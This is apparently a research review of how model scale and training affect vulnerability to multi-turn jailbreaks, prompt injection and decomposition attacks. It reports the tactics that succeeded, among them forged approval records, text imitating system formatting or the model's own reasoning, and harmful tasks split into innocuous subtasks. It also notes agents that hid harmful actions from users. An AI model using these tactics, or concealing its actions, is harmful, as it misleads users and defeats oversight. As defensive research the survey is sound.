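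Understanding a conversation also doesn't protect a model from bad suggestions in it. In *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026), models considered the possible answers to a question one at a time, with a wrong one suggested at each turn. Longer conversations made them more likely to abandon the right answer. Larger models scored higher on ordinary tests but were no better at resisting the suggestions. The only models whose final accuracy sometimes improved in this format had fewer than 5 billion parameters. The suggestions were wrong but not harmful, so safety training probably had little effect on the result.

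### Training can outweigh size

Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same number of parameters, but the multi-turn Red Queen attack succeeded 68.3% of the time on the older model and 37.9% on the newer one. This 30-point difference is larger than the average 26-point gap between the small and large models in the five pairs. Something other than size, most likely a change in training, mattered at least as much.

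Jiang and colleagues then trained three Llama 3.1 models to resist the attack. They collected about 11,200 successful attacks and paired each one with a safe reply. The models learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. On 5,539 test cases that were not in the training data, the results were as follows:

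| Target | Success rate before | Success rate after | MMLU-Pro score before | MMLU-Pro score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 1.2% | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9% | 1.3% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.2% | 0.1% | 64.5 | 64.2 |

The order of the models changed. The 405B model was the most vulnerable before the training and the least vulnerable afterwards, and it kept nearly all of its score on MMLU-Pro, the general test of knowledge and reasoning. Its skill at following a story evidently did not force it to accept this one. (The starting figure for the 8B model is the same as the one for the older Llama 3 8B in the main results, so the researchers may have carried it over from there.)

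This was an easy test, however. The test cases used harmful actions or combinations that were not in the training data, but they reused the same 40 stories, so the models may have learned to recognize Red Queen without becoming better at spotting hidden purposes in general. The researchers also did not check whether the trained models would refuse to help someone who really was trying to prevent a crime. The training was less effective when they mixed in a similar amount of general data on human preferences, with the attack's success rate on the 70B model falling only to 26.0%.

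Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026) found the opposite size effect, without any special training, in models that read images as well as text. In *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, they attacked two versions of LLaVA, an open model, with a three-turn conversation about an image. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of two judges scored the reply 4 or higher out of 5. By the third turn, the attack succeeded for 91.5% of harmful requests on the 7-billion-parameter version and for noticeably fewer on the 13-billion one. They suggest that the larger model had stronger safety training, but they did not test this. With only two sizes tested, vulnerability could also peak at another size.

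Newer tests, however, support the Llama 3 result. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five automated multi-turn attacks on the same two models. Unlike Red Queen, these attacks aim at 159 standard harmful requests, and some of them adapt to the target's replies. The paper allowed each attack at most ten messages and counted a request as a success only if three judges agreed. Four of the five attacks worked better on the 70B model, by 6 to 20 points, and the fifth worked about equally well on both. The tests also show that newer models can be much safer. The strongest attack on GPT-4o succeeded 67.3% of the time, but only 18.3% of the time on GPT-5. GPT-5 runs behind separate safety filters, which may account for some of the difference.

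### More turns, or only more tries?

Multi-turn attacks often give the attacker more chances. If the target refuses, the attacker can reword the message, go back a step or start again, and a study may count the whole effort as one attempt. By the formula for repeated independent tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, an attack that works 5% of the time has this chance of working at least once in 25 tries:

**1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 72%**

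An attack that succeeds 72% of the time with 25 messages may be no better than making 25 independent attempts with a single request that works one time in twenty. To show that the conversation itself matters, a study has to hold the number of tries constant.

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack twice, once with up to 50 messages to the target and once with up to ten. With the lower limit, the success rate of one attack on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, and that of another fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. For two of the five attacks, the limit made little difference on most targets. So extra tries explain a good part of some results in this literature and very little of others.

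The budget also affects the measured gap between model sizes. For one attack, the success rate with the larger budget was 76.6% on Llama 3 8B and 89.9% on the 70B model, a gap of 13 points. With the smaller budget, the rates were 45.3% and 69.2%, a gap of 24 points. The gap was also wider with the smaller budget for three of the other four attacks. With enough tries, an attacker can succeed at least once against almost any model, so a large budget hides differences in how vulnerable the models are.

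Red Queen does not have this problem, since the target replied only once to each prepared conversation. Gibbs and colleagues also ran each prompt only once in each format, and they found a small advantage for multi-turn attacks. Single-message attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time, about 3 percentage points less often than multi-turn attacks. Among cases that the model understood, the difference was about 7 points.

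Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, the most capable Claude model in the test, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only in one message. Of those on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, none worked only over several turns and 33.3% worked only in one message. This fits the Red Queen pattern, in which spreading an attack over several turns makes it more effective on strong models and less effective on weak ones.

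However, chance could produce much of this mismatch. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of working each time, in either format. If the researchers run it once in each format and the results are independent, there is a 32% chance that it works exactly once and a 36% chance that it works at least once. Nearly nine in ten attacks that worked at least once would therefore seem to work in only one format, even though the format made no difference. The direction of the mismatch is more informative than its size, but each model had too few successes to be sure even of the direction. When Gibbs and colleagues ordered all eight models by ability, they saw no sign that the mismatch was smaller in more capable models.

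### How quickly do repeated attempts add up?

The 72% applies to one harmful request. Studies usually report an average over many requests, and that average grows more slowly. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of working on each try and the other half never work. The average success rate for a single try is still 5%. But after 25 tries, about 93% of the first half and none of the second half have worked, so the average is 46%.

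Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what this means for real attacks. They used data from repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. For each request, success grew as the simple formula predicts. The average over all requests usually followed a power law instead:

**−log(average success rate after *k* tries) ≈ *a* · *k*^(−*b*)**

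Here *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models. The power law arises because a few requests are extremely unlikely to work on any one try. Each would eventually succeed, but after many tries only these requests are left, and they slow the rise in the average success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a power law appears exactly when the number of such hard requests follows a power law as their chance of success approaches zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but its results support this explanation. The attacker eventually succeeded on every request, so no hard requests were left to slow the average, and it rose faster than a power law.

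Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and argues that the difficulty of the requests follows a different distribution, with fewer extremely hard cases. The exponent *b* then drifts upwards as the number of tries grows. Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to much faster growth after many tries, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of requests in the test sets. Biroli's statistical model was fitted on at most 100 variations of each request and made good predictions for 10,000. But the tests covered only five open AI models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests added random noise to the AI model's internal input, which a normal user can't do.

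The disagreement matters mainly for predicting what a very persistent attacker could achieve. Both accounts imply that two models with the same attack success rate after one try can have very different rates after 25 tries. Neither account covers a conversation in which the attacker learns from each reply.

Red Queen conversations show the slower growth in practice. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a sample of them on newer models. On Llama 3.1 8B, with Meta's Llama Guard as the judge, 7.0% worked on the first try and 33.6% within ten tries. If every conversation had the same 7.0% chance of working on each try, about 52% would have worked within ten.

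Their results also show how much a comparison between models can depend on the judge. With Llama Guard as the judge, the conversations worked about equally often on Llama 3.1 8B (7.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini (6.2%). With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rates were 7.9% and 58.2%. People who checked a sample of replies to Song and colleagues' own attacks agreed more often with Llama Guard on the Llama model and with GPT-4o mini on the OpenAI model. So a judge's reliability can vary with the target model, which could create an apparent difference between two models or hide a real one.

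### A payment agent and one effective trick

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) studied AI agents that could send money in a simulated bank. The attacks came from a public contest with cash prizes, in which people tried to talk an agent into making forbidden payments. Uchibeke, who works for the company behind a payment check that the study also tested, replayed 4,371 of these attacks on 14 recent models. Each attack ran in two forms, once with only the attacker's last message and once with the full sequence of messages. Under the three policies that allowed payments only to approved recipients, an attack succeeded if money went to anyone else, which could be checked without a judge.

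Without the payment check, the last message alone produced 10 forbidden payments in 39,324 runs, and the full sequence produced 130 in 37,518. The full conversation was therefore about 14 times as effective. Nearly all of the difference came from one category of attack:

| Category | Last message alone | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages imitating the system's own data format | 1 | 112 |
| All other categories together | 9 | 18 |

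Uchibeke traced this category's successes to attacks from just eight contest sessions. The attacker's messages in those sessions included a fake record that the bank's own check had already approved the recipient. Over several turns, these attacks produced 111 forbidden payments. Outside the category, attacks using the full conversation succeeded about twice as often as those using only the last message, but both rates were well below one in a thousand.

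An average over many attacks can therefore suggest a general weakness in conversation when one trick accounts for almost all of the effect. That trick misled the model about what had already happened, and the model then responded reasonably to the false information. It involved little gradual persuasion. The comparison probably also exaggerates the effect of multiple turns, because a last message often makes little sense without the earlier ones. Gibbs and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the same content into both single-turn and multi-turn formats.

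The trick worked on seven of the 14 models, with no obvious relation to capability. Both DeepSeek models in the study made forbidden payments, the cheaper Flash version as well as the Pro. None of the three Claude models did, including the small Haiku 4.5. GPT-6 Astra also resisted, while two models from OpenAI's previous generation did not. However, OpenAI's input filter blocked some of the attacks before they reached Astra.

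### What happens inside the model

If an incremental attack works by hiding harm, a model that understands conversations better should be harder to fool. Researchers can test part of this by examining a model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They average the states for harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests on similar topics, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of internal states, and a new request's position along it indicates how strongly the model represents the request as harmful.

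Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B during three kinds of automated multi-turn attack. They measured how well the direction separated harmful conversations from harmless ones at early, middle and late stages. The separation was weak at first and generally became clearer as the conversation continued. It was clearest when the model had the whole conversation, and usually weaker when the researchers removed the history or combined all the turns into one message. The models were therefore using information from earlier turns, not just reacting to a more explicit final request.

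Husieva and Alvarez also calculated a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, as a rough stand-in for refusal. It was only weakly related to the direction for harm. A model could detect that a conversation had become harmful and still answer. This suggests that the attacks worked less by hiding the harm than by keeping the harm signal from leading to a refusal. However, the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not change the signal to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

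An earlier study seems to show the opposite. According to Husieva and Alvarez, Bullwinkel and colleagues found in 2025 that, as an attack on Llama 3 8B progressed, the internal states for the model's own final answer moved towards the region typical of harmless text. The two results are compatible because Husieva and Alvarez looked at the user's messages, while Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's replies. The model may register a harmful request and then process its own answer as ordinary text, but this remains a guess because the earlier study used only five hand-written attacks on one model.

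All of these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the link between detecting harm and refusing gets stronger with size. If even small models detect the harm, better comprehension alone may add little protection. The Red Queen defence fits this reading, because its training left the models' general abilities almost unchanged but taught them to refuse a kind of conversation they had previously complied with.

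## Does better instruction following make a model obey the wrong instructions?

The Red Queen defence worked because the researchers already knew which kind of conversation to train against. Developers often don't know this. Wei and colleagues argue that each new skill lets a model understand requests in forms that its safety training never covered.

### When skills outrun safety training

The argument is that training a model to follow instructions carries over to new kinds of input better than training it to refuse. A model trained to follow instructions will follow them in almost any form it can read, including forms that no trainer thought of. Refusal training carries over less well, so the model obeys some requests it understands because it never learned to refuse them in that form.

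Wei and colleagues wrote 32 harmful requests in a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to understand only three of them, refusing two and answering one. Its other 29 responses were unclear. GPT-4 understood all 32, refusing 21 and answering 11. It answered only one of the same requests in plain English, so its refusals largely, but not fully, carried over to the encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one of the three requests it seemed to understand, about the same proportion as GPT-4. Three cases are weak evidence, but they give no sign that GPT-4 was more willing to comply with what it understood.

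Greater scale also made GPT-4 safer against simpler attacks, but it exposed the model to more complex ones. A popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. The strongest attack on GPT-4 combined several techniques and worked 94% of the time. Such combinations failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not follow them.

Wei and colleagues expect the number of possible combinations to grow very quickly. Ten techniques give an attacker 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, ways to use at least one of them, and an eleventh raises the number to 2,047. This count exaggerates the danger, because a model that recognizes the underlying harmful request can refuse many combinations at once. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination lies outside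 its safety training.

The argument would be wrong if refusals generalized as widely as skills do. Researchers could test this by giving models of several sizes the same refusal training, then making harmful requests in forms the training left out. If the larger models refused these as often as plain requests, new skills would not be creating gaps in the safety training. Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 can't settle this, since the two models probably differed in safety training as well as scale. A well-defended modern model doesn't refute the argument either, because its developer may have extended the safety training, and Wei and colleagues predict failures only where developers don't.

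Their results for Claude v1.3 show how narrow such training can be. Anthropic had apparently trained this model against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack, as well as a harmless control request in the same style. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) found that a single-prompt attack that requires skill from the target worked better on larger models than on smaller ones from the same families.

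### Copying a sentence that contains a command

A prompt injection can be written in plain English, so a model that gets better at following instructions may also get better at following injected ones.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report the first large test of this idea. They ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger models do worse, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. One winning task consisted of 1,000 prompts that told a model to repeat or capitalize sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Each prompt gave several worked examples, then a sentence containing a command. The correct response was to repeat or capitalize the whole sentence, including the command.

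The researchers measured the loss on the correct text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Anthropic used the same measure for harmful answers in many-shot attacks, but here a high value means the model was failing. The loss fell as training compute rose to about 10^21 calculations. Beyond that point it rose in every series of models, so performance followed an inverted U.

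McKenzie and colleagues attribute the curve's shape to two skills that appear at different model sizes. The smallest models cannot copy the sentence. Somewhat larger ones can continue the pattern in the examples, so they copy the command like any other text. The largest start to obey the command instead of copying it. The highest losses among large models came from two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained further using human ratings, which fits the idea that skill at following instructions made the models vulnerable.

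However, the loss is a poor guide to how often such an attack would succeed. It doubles when the probability of the correct text falls from 1% to 0.01%, yet the model would fail almost every time in either case. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that growing confidence in a wrong response could produce some of the trend. In the example they print, the loss also measures only the first word of the sentence, so it shows that the model was unlikely to start copying, but not that it would have carried out the command.

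### Do larger models recover?

Some of the contest's other tasks showed the opposite curve, with performance falling as models got larger and then recovering. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. For example, a model may have to say which of two things a beagle is *not*. A small model can't handle the format and guesses. A larger one connects beagles with dogs, overlooks the "not", and confidently gives the wrong answer. An even larger model may notice the "not". On one logic task, most of the large models scored close to 0%, but GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

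*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) reports that most of the downward trends reversed when other researchers repeated the contest's tasks on much larger models. But GPT-4 scored below chance on a task that asked for a new ending to a famous quotation, and in another study it did worse than smaller models from its own family.

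By the same explanation, resistance to prompt injection could recover as models become more capable. Acting on a command is easier than remembering an earlier order to ignore it, so a model might learn to do the former first. The contest's data show the decline but no recovery.

Sun and Miceli-Barone looked for the pattern in translation. They took 817 questions and asked models to translate them, with an added sentence telling the model to answer the question instead. They counted a response as a success if it ended in a question mark, a crude test that a model can pass by repeating the question untranslated. The results depended on the models and the prompt:

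- When GPT-3 and InstructGPT, its instruction-trained counterpart, translated from English into German or French, accuracy peaked at the second or third of four sizes and then dropped sharply. Two later models of the same size as the largest reversed the drop.
- Llama 2 got worse with size when the prompt contained no example translation. With one example, it improved with size or dipped only slightly.
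- The chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, first got worse with size and then better.

A single example therefore changed the direction of the trend in Llama 2. But adding examples doesn't reliably fix the problem, since the prompts in the Inverse Scaling Prize already contained several and the larger models still did worse. Without an example, larger Llama 2 models also did worse on ordinary questions with no rival command added, so some of their apparent vulnerability came from a greater tendency to answer any question they saw.

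Familiarity with a language had a similar effect. Under attack, the models kept translating 62.9% of the time from German into English, but only 48.6% from English into German. Sun and Miceli-Barone think a question is more distracting in the language a model knows best. Their results on instruction training differ from the contest's, where the models with such training had the highest losses. "Instruction training" covers many procedures, though, and teaching a model to obey requests doesn't necessarily teach it which request to obey when two conflict.

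### Evidence from newer models

All of those models are several generations old. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer families on choosing the document that best matches a query, a job that search engines now give to language models. They added text to a document that the model had passed over, either ordering the model to choose that document or changing the definition of a good match. An attack succeeded if the model then switched to that document. The table gives success rates for comparisons between two documents, with the text added at the end of the passed-over document.

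| Model | Order to choose the document | Changed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Vulnerability mostly rose with size in Gemma 3. In Qwen3 it was irregular, and the smallest model was the easiest of all to command.

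Part of Gemma's trend reflects how well each model ranks. Yin and colleagues also had the models rank 100 search results per query and scored the top ten from 0 to 1. Without any attack, Gemma 3 1B scored 0.23, far below the 0.51 of a traditional keyword search. The attack hardly changed its score because it was barely ranking the results anyway. The larger models started with higher scores and could lose more, so it is fairer to compare the share of its normal score that each model lost. Averaged over four attacks, Qwen3 0.6B lost 55%, Qwen3 1.7B lost 52%, Qwen3 14B lost 74% and Qwen3 32B lost 66%. The larger models still did worse, but the gap was much smaller than in some of the success rates.

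But a model can be competent without this weakness. Google's Flan-T5 models, with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, scored 0.66 and 0.69 without an attack, about as well as Gemma 3 4B, and their scores didn't drop under attack. When the models had to choose between documents, injections succeeded only about 3% of the time. Flan-T5 has an older design in which one part reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suspect that this makes the models less prone to obey whatever comes last. They also couldn't produce a ranked list in the required format, so some of their resistance may come from being less flexible at following instructions.

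Two other studies found no steady trend. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted commands in data that Qwen2.5 models were supposed to process. The attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time against the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 37.5% against 1.5 billion, 37.1% against 3 billion, 47.0% against 7 billion and 42.5% against 14 billion. The 14-billion model was compressed to fit on one graphics card, which may have affected its behaviour. Chance could also easily explain the 4.5-point drop from 7 to 14 billion, since each model was tested on at most 480 prompts. The rise from 3 to 7 billion is harder to attribute to chance, and competence cannot explain it, because both models did the ordinary task perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B also did the task perfectly, but the attacks succeeded against it only 27.1% of the time.

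*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested a much wider range of models, 20 in all, from 1.5 billion to a trillion parameters. Wang planted false facts, preferences and instructions in an agent's prompts and tools and checked whether they turned up in its responses. Every model was susceptible. The rate was lowest for the smallest model (20%), highest for an 8-billion-parameter Llama (100%), and 50% for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Among the seven models tested under matching conditions, size explained 25% of the variation, but chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong about a quarter of the time. With only seven models, only a very strong relationship would have stood out from chance, and Wang says the result does not prove that size has no effect.

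Some of Wang's planted text was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user says anything. A model is supposed to trust that text, so following it isn't always a mistake. Llama 3.1 8B rejected false facts that contradicted what it had learned, but it still followed planted preferences ten turns later in every run. General knowledge can help a model recognize a false claim, but it can't reveal that an instruction to recommend a certain product came from an attacker. Two Qwen models lacked even the protection against false facts.

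### What public competitions found

An agent reads emails, web pages and files as it works, and anyone who can add text to one of these can try to give the agent orders. In two large competitions on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI, members of the public attacked such agents for prize money.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a test in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of simulated workplaces. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The organizers then ran a selection of 4,700 attacks on 19 models. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were large exceptions, so the organizers called the link limited. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored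 better on capability tests, but its robustness did not improve by a comparable amount.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, which tested only attacks hidden in outside material. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then wrote a final message that hid it from the user. Of 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, was −0.31. Stronger models again did slightly better, but with 13 models, chance would produce a correlation that large about 30% of the time.

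Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have nearly the same GPQA score, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus, the reverse of the Gemma result. The comparison is imperfect because Haiku ran with extended reasoning on and the other two did not, and because contestants could choose which models to attack.

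The requirement that the final message hide the attack complicates the comparison further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which together give the 8.5%. Among the Claude models, Opus took fewer harmful actions than Haiku and also hid a smaller share of them (23.7%, compared with 41.9%).

Attacks that had beaten strong defences were the most likely to work on other models. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus against the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easier targets, worked on Opus. A good share of the Opus attacks therefore did not depend on skills that only Opus had. If Opus were vulnerable mainly because it could understand more elaborate instructions, attacks on it should rarely work on weaker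 models. The attacks that failed on other models may have needed such skills, or they may have failed for other reasons, since an attack does not always work twice even on the same model.

Neither competition provides much evidence about very long tasks. In the second, the organizers placed the injected text at the end of a prepared record of earlier work, and the agent had one turn to respond. A real agent on a long job may read thousands of documents. If 100 of them contained independent attacks that each worked 0.5% of the time, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Better models can take on longer jobs, so they may face more attacks even if they resist each one better.

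### Teaching a model whose instructions count

The large differences between developers suggest that training matters more than size. Developers can, for example, train a model to rank its sources of instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the usual order, in which messages from the system or the developer rank above requests from users and text from tools. Under this order, the model should follow lower-ranking text only when it doesn't conflict with higher-ranking text.

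Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a command to delete a database. Ordinary instruction training rewards a model for following requests, which gives it little reason to treat the email's command differently from the user's request. Training on priorities adds examples of this conflict, rewarding the model for summarizing the email and penalizing it for deleting anything. In other examples, a user with the authority to delete the database gives the same command, and training rewards the model for obeying. Because the wording is identical, the model can do well on both kinds of example only by taking into account where the command came from.

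This training teaches a model which instructions to follow. A better grasp of language should then help the defender, since the model has to understand what the user wants before it can notice that an instruction in a document conflicts with it. The training may also explain how the trend can run one way in Gemma 3 and the other way in Claude 4.5, although neither study tested this.

According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Eric Wallace and colleagues first attempted such training in 2024, using artificial conflicts between three levels of authority to train GPT-3.5. The 2026 paper extends the idea to five levels and treats violations of the highest-ranking rules as the most serious. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) confirms that the 2024 training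 made the model more resistant to commands from less trusted sources, but points out that only someone who can retrain a model can use this defence.

Models may already have much of the information they need to tell instructions from data. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Qwen2.5 7B to tell whether the model was processing a command as an instruction or as data. Given one case of each, the classifier ranked them correctly about 92% of the time, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier that saw only surface features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance. Yet the same model obeyed 47.0% of the planted commands.

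The researchers then changed the model's internal states while it worked as an agent in a simulated Slack workspace. Weakening the signal that separated instructions from data lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%. Weakening a different signal, calculated by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, lowered it to 21.2%. A model's ability to recognize where a command came from therefore seems partly separate from its ability to act on that knowledge, much as Husieva and Alvarez found for recognizing harm and refusing, so a larger model that recognized sources better would not automatically be safer.

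Training a model specifically to resist prompt injection doesn't guarantee that it will be robust either. The second competition included SecAlign 70B, which Meta built for this purpose, but Dziemian and colleagues group it with other downloadable models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

Another weakness is that the ranking depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training gives text with a high-priority label more influence over the model, so an attacker who can forge the label benefits from training that was meant to help. The contestants' most effective strategy, which worked in 4.3% of attempts, was to plant text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Imitations of system formatting and of earlier messages were among the attacks that carried over best to other models. The fake payment record in Uchibeke's study was a similar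 forgery. Software outside the model can remove some forgeries before the model reads them, as Ackerman and Panickssery did with the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's.

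## Does skill at multi-step tasks help attackers who split up a harmful one?

In a decomposition attack, the attacker is the legitimate user and every instruction looks harmless, so teaching a model whose instructions to follow doesn't help. If each subtask arrives in a fresh session, the target model has no earlier turns to judge it by and may see only a request to read some rows from a database or tidy up a web page. Honest users often ask for the same things, so even a perfect judge of intent would have to allow most of these requests. Capability should therefore favour the attacker more clearly here than in the other three attacks.

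### Combining models that are safe alone

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) credits David Glukhov and others with arguing in 2023 that refusals cannot guarantee safety, because some harmful tasks are made up entirely of harmless ones. The paper extends this argument to attackers who use two models. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The attacker gives the difficult part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy part to a weak model that doesn't.

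In their main test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A Claude 3 model wrote a sound program, and a weaker open model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the program both worked and contained the flaw. The success rate is the share of 300 cases that passed.

| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Sonnet | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
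| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

Opus never succeeded alone, since the Claude models nearly always refused to write flawed code. Llama 2 70B rarely succeeded alone because it lacked the skill. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, and Opus never received a harmful request. (The two Mistral models were hardly "safe" to begin with, as each succeeded alone about a quarter of the time.)

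Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as either model improves, but the evidence is much better for the weak model. Averaged over the five weak models, the success rate was 23.7% with both Haiku and Sonnet and 27.5% with Opus, so moving from the smallest Claude to the largest added less than 4 points. Replacing Llama 2 13B with the 70B version added about 38 points whichever Claude model was used. A stronger target only helps the attacker if the innocent part of the task is too hard for a weaker one, and perhaps Haiku could already answer most of the programming questions, which were at the level of an advanced class.

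In another test, the weak model (Mixtral) invented harmless tasks related to a hacking script, the strong model (Opus) solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. Mixtral on its own succeeded on 10.8% of 130 scripts, and with Opus's help it succeeded on 21.5%. Here the attacker benefited from the weak model's in-context learning as well as the strong model's programming.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied attackers who want information instead of a program. An attack success rate doesn't fit this case well, because no single answer has to be harmful. They measured how much the attacker learned, using multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and chemistry. If *p* is the probability that the attacking model gives to the correct answer before it questions the target, and *q* the probability afterwards, the leakage is:

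**leakage = *q* · log(*q*/*p*)**

The logarithm measures the relative increase in confidence. The *q* in front gives more weight to attackers who end up fairly sure of the answer. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the leakage is about 1.98 for the first and about 0.02 for the second (with natural logarithms).

The attacking model, Mistral 7B or Llama 8B, broke each forbidden question into innocent ones and sent them to a larger model behind a filter. On the biology questions, Mistral got an average leakage of 0.95 this way, compared with 0.43 from an automated jailbreak that tried to get the forbidden answer directly. Splitting the question also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack instead of 1.15. With Llama as the attacker, splitting again produced about twice as much leakage as the jailbreak. On chemistry, the advantage was clear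 for Llama but could have been due to chance for Mistral.

The measure subtracts what the attacker already knew, so a target model can add to it only if it has information the attacker lacks. A very weak target would score well because it has little such information to leak. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage must make the model less useful to honest users, because attackers and honest users need some of the same facts.

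### Seven agents and 253 harmful tasks

Those experiments used models that only produced text or images. Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench, published in June 2026 and later revised, to test agents that can act on databases, code repositories, file storage and messaging systems. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of the steps in a crime such as invoice fraud or tampering with an audit log. They then filled in the details to produce 253 tasks, and GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

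Each agent received every task in two forms. In the whole form, it got one prompt describing the harmful goal. In the split form, the agent got the subtasks one at a time, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each one. Its changes to files and database entries remained, and were its only link to the earlier steps.

An attack succeeded if every required change had taken place in the simulated workplace. Fixed rules, rather than a model judge, checked about three-quarters of these changes. The refusal rate is the share of tasks on which the agent openly declined the request or, in the split form, any subtask.

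| Agent | Whole: refused | Whole: succeeded | Split: refused | Split: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |

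Every agent except Qwen refused at least 88.3% of the tasks when they were whole and at most 16.6% when they were split. These agents' success rates rose from at most 2.8% on whole tasks to between 42.7% and 68.3% on split ones. A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks, of which there were about six, so the refusal rate per subtask was even lower. It would be roughly 1% to 3% if refusals were independent.

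### Willing or able?

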